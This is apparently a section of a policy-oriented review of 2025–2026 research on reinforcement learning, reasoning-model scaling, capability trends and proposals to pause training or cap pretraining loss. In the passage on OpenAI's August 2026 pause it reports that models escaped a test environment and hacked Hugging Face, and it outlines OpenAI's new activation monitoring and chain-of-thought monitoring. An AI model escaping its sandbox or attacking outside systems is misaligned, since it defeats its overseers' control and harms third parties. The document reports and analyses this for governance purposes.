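The subject matter of the pretraining data also limited what reinforcement learning could do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems set in a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to that setting, even on the longest problems, when the share was 1%, but not when it was zero or 0.1%. For the same total compute, continued pretraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

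Several teams asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and their answers conflict. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned single functions, such as *f* and *g*, but never saw *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar success, provided the model has first mastered the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems failed unless fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Perhaps a model that has never linked two parts almost never completes three, and so never earns a reward.

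The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising skills separately might not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practice on the combined tasks improved the separate skills.

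In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed new methods forming. They pretrained a model on an invented language of 20 symbols, with rules for replacing a string of symbols with a single one. The task was to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On the 32 hardest test problems, the pretrained model failed in all of 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, a shortcut that did not appear in its pretraining. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" instead of first replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a".

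Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, whereas the starting model had rarely solved any in 1,024. But the problems in both experiments were hard only because the step-by-step solution did not fit within the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of them using the steps it already knew. The training produced a new method, but the results are weaker evidence that it made a new kind of problem solvable.

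On long tasks, it becomes harder to distinguish sharpening old skills from adding new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning by making each small step more reliable. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts and has only a 4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time on a single attempt. Measured by pass@k at any practical k, the model has gained an ability, even though training taught it no new step.

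### How pretraining loss and reinforcement learning interact

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled study, examined how much the result of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining before it. The researchers used chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, written as tokens. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

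The score after reinforcement learning followed the pretraining loss closely. Among models that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, the ranking by loss nearly matched the ranking by puzzle score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10<sup>16</sup> operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10<sup>20</sup>. Shen and colleagues summarised the relation as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

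Here *R* is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, *L* is the pretraining loss, *C*<sub>RL</sub> is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *C*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount of compute. *f* gives the score at that reference amount and is higher when the loss is lower. *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grew mainly with the number of pretraining tokens *T*, and slightly with the number of weights *N*.

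Suppose one model scores 45% with the reference amount of reinforcement learning, a second model with a higher loss scores 40%, and each gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in that amount. The second model would reach 45% with ten times the reference amount. Loss therefore predicts which model will score higher only when both have had similar post-training. This fits the finding that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss.

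Better pretraining still gives a higher starting point and faster progress, so a limit on loss would slow later gains without stopping them. The formula covers only the range before progress levels off. Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for models with 20 million weights, where lower loss also went with a higher ceiling. They found the main pattern again in 14 versions saved during the pretraining of a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematics.

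The chess results support both sides of the dispute over latent ability. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, and sometimes made a wrong top-ranked move more likely instead. Shen and colleagues describe the correct moves that rose into the top three as nearly absent before training. Yet a move with a probability of 4% has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count many of these moves as latent.

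### What each answer means for a pause

If reinforcement learning only draws out latent ability, existing base models will already have capability that ordinary tests miss when a pause begins. Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-weight base model solved 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts. None of six reinforcement learning algorithms brought the score on one attempt within 40 points of that. Developers could still work on closing that gap during a pause on pretraining. But the latent ability would be finite, and regulators could estimate it in advance by giving base models many attempts at checkable tasks. If post-training were banned too, anyone with the weights and a way to check answers could still get at some of it by sampling repeatedly.

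If reinforcement learning adds ability, initial tests of a base model cannot show how capable the models later trained from it will become. A pause on pretraining alone would then still allow models to gain ability, and regulators would have to keep testing post-trained models or limit reinforcement learning.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning both draws out existing ability and adds some. In fields that pretraining covers well, short runs mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Longer runs, and practice on problems at the edge of a model's ability, let it solve some new problems by building on skills from pretraining. A pause on pretraining might therefore limit which subjects a model can learn more than how good it becomes at them. Even that limit could be weak for frontier models, because the public web touches on most subjects and a small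 amount of exposure was enough in experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue.

### Tasks without a checker

When answers are easy to check, it makes little difference whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what the base model has. Either way, developers get models that solve more problems without new pretraining. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program can run each attempted attack on a copy of it and see whether it works. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, which takes more computation but achieves the same result as a better model.

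Without a checker, latent ability and usable ability come apart. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems from four years. At 256 attempts the two models were level, with 61.6% for the base and 61.4% for the trained version, so by that measure the training had added nothing. The results for one and sixteen attempts are more informative about ordinary use. The middle column, averaged here over the four years, shows what a user without the answers could get by taking the model's most common answer:

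| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 answers | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

If an answer key is used to pick out any correct answer among sixteen attempts, the base model scores 30.0%, compared with 19.3% for a single attempt by the trained model. If the answer is chosen by vote instead, the base model's sixteen attempts score only 16.7%. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the right answer appears 5% of the time and a particular wrong one 10%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. This is also why 64 attempts helped GPT-4o so little on AIME.

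Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried to draw out the latent ability without training. One method made the base model favour the complete answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. This raised scores by two or three points on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

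Another method worked much better, but it needed the trained model. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This affected only 4% of tokens yet recovered about 90% of the gain. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it was unreliable at the few choices the rest depended on.

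AIME is an imperfect stand-in for tasks without a checker, because the developer had the answers during training even though the user did not. A business plan or a piece of historical analysis may have no reliable check during either training or use. Any gain on such tasks must then carry over from checkable tasks or come from a reward model trained on people's judgements, and most of these experiments test neither. R1's AlpacaEval score rose sharply after DeepSeek trained it with reward models, but the AlpacaEval judge was also a model.

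Some tasks allow only one attempt. An agent that transfers money or changes a live computer system cannot make 64 attempts and keep the best, because the first one has consequences. A base model's latent ability is of little use for such tasks until post-training makes it reliable. A pause that leaves post-training unrestricted would therefore allow a large practical gain on them, even if reinforcement learning added no ability measurable by pass@k.

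## 2025 to 2026: how much comes from longer thinking, and how far one base model can be pushed

Reasoning training improves a model's answers at any given length and also teaches the model to make good use of much longer chains of thought. The difference matters for a pause because a rule about training can stop a developer from improving a model further, but it does not limit how long the finished model thinks or how much its users pay for that thinking.

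### Splitting the gain

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses Epoch AI's data to separate the two effects for a pair of Anthropic models. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, which probably had the same base model but no reasoning training.

On a chart of 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives an estimate of what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the older model did. The gap between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more, up to about 30 times as much. Ord's figures for three tests, one of them a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam,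 are:

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row probably overstates the share, because a score cannot fall below zero, so the true curve must flatten near the bottom. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who gathered the data at Epoch AI, attributed about half of the gain to training and half to length. They measured the training effect by switching off 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

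The split also depends on which change is counted first. Ord counts the gain from training first, then the gain from longer chains. If the extra computation came first, it would achieve little, as with GPT-4o's 64 attempts at each AIME problem, and nearly all of the gain would appear to come from training. Longer thinking produces most of the improvement only in a model that has learned to use it.

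### Reading the slopes of OpenAI's charts

Ord then asks what happens when a developer adds more reinforcement learning to a model that already reasons. The main evidence is two OpenAI charts that plot o1's accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. A later version of the charts shows relative values on the compute axes, each of which spans a factor of about 100.

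If a score *S* rises in a straight line on such a chart, then

$$S = S_0 + m \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where *C* is the compute, *S*<sub>0</sub> is the score at a starting amount *C*<sub>0</sub>, and *m* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. Raising the score by Δ*S* points therefore means multiplying the compute by 10<sup>Δ*S*/*m*</sup>.

On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises the model's score from about 20% to about 80%, so the slope *m* is 30 points per tenfold increase. On the reinforcement learning chart, 100 times more compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%, so *m* is about 16.5. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord treats the slope as half that of inference, or 15 points, which gives 10,000 times.

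A chart from the launch of o3 supports the lower slope. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases a thousandfold for o1 and a further tenfold for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a 60-point rise takes about 7,400 times more compute.

Ord also compares how many tokens different models need for the same score. o3 was trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens. This matches the slopes, which imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should be worth about a threefold increase in inference. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Ord uses the same pattern to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, so the GPT-5 result is not an independent check of the pattern.

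Each GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and Ord estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match such a step. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, six instead of three, so its compute would have to grow about a millionfold. Ord attributes this inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt. It may get a single right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining it has something to learn at every token.

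The gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning started at such a small scale. Ord guesses that it had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. For xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five data centres as large as its existing one.

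### How firm the 10,000-fold figure is

The estimate rests on a few points from one company's charts, on an exam with 30 problems. Small errors in the slope have large effects because the slope is in an exponent. If reinforcement learning added 20 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, a 60-point rise would need 1,000 times more compute, not 10,000. The straight line can also hold only in the middle of the scale, because a model at 88% has just 12 points left to gain, even if further training would make it much better at harder problems. For other companies, Ord argues only indirectly that training probably did not scale much better, since their reasoning models were about as good as OpenAI's.

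The main published reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. It cites a study that found a training recipe with more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. If a better recipe doubled the slope on Ord's charts, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Epoch AI thinks the methods have probably improved considerably since then, partly through better and more varied training tasks.

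Epoch AI also notes that developers have put much of their later effort into extending reinforcement learning to new kinds of work, which a mathematics exam would not measure. On some long software tasks, the older models failed no matter how much computation they used.

The reply disputes how lasting the cost of longer thinking will be. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same that December. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may overstate the capability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

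A ban on all training would prevent further savings from training smaller models to imitate larger ones or teaching a model to reason more concisely. Developers could still buy better chips and write more efficient software for running existing models. If those two improvements halved the price of a token each year, the same budget would buy four times as much thinking after two years. At 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking, that would add about 18 points to a score in the middle of a test's range.

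### Growth from a small base

Epoch AI had argued in 2025, before Ord, that reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much reasoning training. At that pace, compute for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. If reasoning training started at 1% of the compute in the largest runs, it would catch up with them in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, and a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

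It was uncertain at first how much computation reinforcement learning needed. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations for it, less than 1% of the pretraining of the Meta model it came from. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. But both models had first learned from reasoning written by other models, so their figures were a poor guide to what advancing the frontier required. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

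Later disclosures mostly support the argument about compute. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached an equal split but were close. DeepSeek reported in December that post-training for V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compared the resources needed for frontier post-training with those needed for pretraining at the beginning of 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

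Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. A cap on total compute would then limit post-training almost as tightly as pretraining, but it would hardly have affected R1.

Epoch AI suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow as well, and Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth in reinforcement learning ran out. No slowdown had appeared by the middle of 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the next ten months, to Claude Fable 5. The later models also benefited from better methods and in some cases newer base models, so progress could continue despite a limit on cheap growth in reinforcement learning, and the scores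 don't refute the estimate of how reinforcement learning scales.

### The acceleration, company by company

Over a longer period, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by about 14 a year among reasoning models. Epoch AI dates this acceleration to April 2024. It also finds a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024 in the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR compiles. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half of the time.

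Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

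So the index suggests a jump followed by faster improvement, at least in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It does not isolate the cause, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and greater spending on inference all arrived within a few months. The frontier also moves between companies and base models, so its trend is weak evidence of what happens when the base model stays fixed.

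In November 2026 the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), broke the trend down by company. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but they did in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company accelerated once, and the frontier followed whichever was ahead.

The public scores broadly agree. OpenAI's best score rose 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 21 points in the following 15 months. Anthropic's best score rose 20 points in the 19 months to September 2025, about 13 a year. It then rose faster, at about 22 points a year measured to Fable 5 in June 2026, but only 16 measured to Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier.

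Anthropic's earlier record is also evidence against the idea that reasoning training alone explains fast progress. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year, before the company had released any reasoning model. Those models had other advantages over their predecessors, and may help explain why Epoch AI's estimated turning point comes five months before o1-preview.

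nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration of late 2025 was the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI. One difficulty is that Anthropic had released its first model with a thinking mode in February 2025, so the explanation requires the company to have expanded this training substantially only months afterwards.

The suggestion was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence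 METR considered most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted a one-time jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If this reading is right, a pause on larger pretraining runs would have prevented the jump, but it would have had much less effect if nostalgebraist's reading is right.

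### A large step, then a continuing climb

The frontier trend mixes these causes, so model series with the same or nearly the same base provide better evidence about a fixed base. The table gives their scores on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's models had almost equal pretraining losses, as did Anthropic's. DeepSeek's last two models had some continued pretraining as well as further post-training.

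| Company | Model | Date | Index | Gain over the model before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 4.3 |
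| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek | R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 1.5 |

OpenAI gained 18.3 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, which would have taken about three years at the older rate of 6 points a year. DeepSeek's first round of reasoning training added as much as a little over one year at the older rate, and it came within a month of V3's release.

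Scores kept rising after the large step that came with the first reasoning models. DeepSeek gained another 6.8 points between R1 and V3.2, or nearly 8 points a year. That is well below the frontier's 14 points a year, but faster than the frontier's rate before reasoning models. Individual steps are uncertain, since the likely ranges for R1 and its May update overlap, but the rise over the whole series is clear. OpenAI improved faster, at about 13 points a year from o1 to o3. None of the three series had clearly levelled off by its last model.

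How much longer the climb could last is less certain. gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before March 2026. In that time, OpenAI's best score rose by almost 30 points, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Pro. If gw is right, larger pretraining runs contributed little to that rise. But OpenAI could still have improved its base models with better data and methods, so the rise can't be attributed to a single base model.

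Grok 4 suggests that each further gain took more compute. It scored 146.9, which is 7.8 points above Grok 3. If xAI built it on Grok 3's base model, as outsiders commonly assume, the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the gain was only slightly larger than R1's. R1's gain took about 5% as many chip-hours as training its base model. The comparison is rough because Grok 3 was a stronger starting point than R1's base, but it fits Ord's view that the early gains took the least compute.

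### Run-time spending during a pause

A large part of these gains depends on longer thinking at run time. The scores above are for models allowed to think at length. Epoch AI's index, for example, rates 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. Ord estimates that about 60% to 90% of that model's improvement came from longer chains of thought, although the estimate covers only one pair of models and three tests. Users who could not afford the extra tokens would have seen a much smaller improvement.

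A pause on training would not limit run-time spending, but how much that spending could add depends on the models that exist when the pause begins. If governments had stopped all training in the summer of 2024, before o1, the best available models would have gained little from longer thinking. If governments had stopped only pretraining, developers could still have taught those models to reason, and longer thinking would then have added more.

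According to Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, good evidence suggests that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved with longer thinking only up to about the length they had used during reinforcement learning. On this view, a model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens would have done no better with a million. Some newer models keep improving well beyond their training length, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

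Tillman's baseline is the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls, so that a few unusually long training tasks do not distort the comparison. If a model keeps improving up to 20 times that baseline and then stops, its ceiling is 20. Outsiders can rarely calculate the ceiling because they do not know how much compute a developer used per task. Tillman believes that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress.

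If a pause had frozen all training when o1 was the best model, users could have improved its answers by paying for more thinking, but only up to a fairly low limit. With the newer kind of model, large thinking budgets could keep producing abilities that nobody saw during training, even with the weights unchanged. Safety tests run on an ordinary budget could miss those abilities.

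## August to December 2026: a pause in reinforcement learning and proposed limits on pretraining loss

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. A pause on pretraining alone would have allowed all the reinforcement learning that OpenAI stopped.

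### What OpenAI stopped and why

OpenAI's main reasons were that its models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It had disclosed its concern about Astra on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capability, which its safety policy defines as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

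OpenAI paused more than reinforcement learning. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let them resume case by case, under tighter controls. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work. The announcement doesn't mention a halt to pretraining.

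It is unclear what became of the largest run. Before going ahead with it, OpenAI intended to use smaller runs to learn more about how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model could have come from a smaller run.

When developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, the model can do damage before training ends, because it carries out tasks, often by running code and using tools. Pretraining mostly lacks this risk, since the model only predicts existing text. OpenAI already regarded its frontier reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of frontier models as its riskiest work, because they could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

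OpenAI also increased the compute this training needs by adding a new monitoring system, which inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the activity. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning with tools on its more capable models, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. The same amount of inference compute would then allow about a sixth fewer attempts.

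The pause is weak evidence about which stage of training adds the most capability. OpenAI was trying to secure the systems in which its models act. Astra must also have been pretrained already, since the company had tested its hacking ability, so reinforcement learning was the main step left to stop. But the episode shows that a developer can halt reinforcement learning while other work continues, although outsiders had only the company's statement as evidence that it had done so.

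### Pachocki's case for a limit on loss

Forlini reports that at the briefing on the August pause, Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, observes that this left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed measuring it by pretraining loss.

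The proposal rests on Pachocki's argument that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. An ideal compressor using the model's predictions would need 1.43 bits per token at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, and 1.10 at a loss of 0.76. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki sees fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to bring out abilities latent in the base model.

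Pachocki also argues that loss makes a more durable yardstick than benchmarks do. Models soon score close to the maximum on most benchmarks, whereas developers have used loss for years, and lower values have reliably come with new abilities. The published figures for 13 OpenAI models support this, and KIberblick lists the main stages:

| Pretraining loss | Model | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
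|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful chains of thought, from which the reasoning models developed |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A newer model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further major abilities that nobody can name in advance |

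Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone, after which the next limit would apply. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

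The urgency came from OpenAI's experience with mathematics. Soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to old problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Pachocki concedes that companies measure loss on different text, so their figures cannot be compared, and that loss has no direct connection to any task. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator choosing between limits of 0.74 and 0.70 would therefore have little idea which abilities the difference would allow.

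Nobody knows how low the loss can go. On OpenAI's test text, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the minimum could correspond to large advances.

The most important concession for reasoning models is that writing out a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. This is compatible with Pachocki's theory, since much of o3's ability might have been latent in GPT-4o's base model. But a limit on loss would not stop developers from drawing out that ability, and the reinforcement learning experiments suggest that long training can also add abilities the base model lacked.

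### A sevenfold acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published its analysis of the figures. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. They left out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Before that, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

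At the new rate, models would reach the abilities Pachocki expects much sooner. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with about two years and nine months at the old rate.

The figure of seven partly reflects how slow OpenAI's progress had been. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. At 0.022 a year, that decline would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models no more than about a year apart. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then showed little difference in loss. The old rate therefore averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. The recent decline is very fast compared with the plateau, but much less unusual compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

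Mowshowitz mentions a doubt about GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which affects the estimate of the old rate more than that of the new one. If the tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale. That would add about two years of progress at the old rate and make the later acceleration look smaller. The decline since February would stay the same, provided the recent models share a tokenizer.

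The small amount of test text matters less here, because the drop from about 0.90 to 0.76 is too large to dismiss as noise, especially since every model was tested on the same text.

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. The test text is computer code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference in models with public weights, which counts against this explanation, and Mowshowitz also doubts that the curve is an artifact. But results from open models cannot show whether OpenAI's own shift towards code exaggerated the bend in its curve. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on ordinary prose would help answer that.

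If the acceleration is real, its cause affects how long it will last. gw offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then trained larger models with computing power it had not been able to use well before. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a very large training run of three or four months. If so, progress should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

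Anthropic's figures suggest that OpenAI's recovery does not fully explain the rapid progress in pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the loss curve that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index. Anthropic made this progress at about the same time as OpenAI, without OpenAI's backlog to explain it, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

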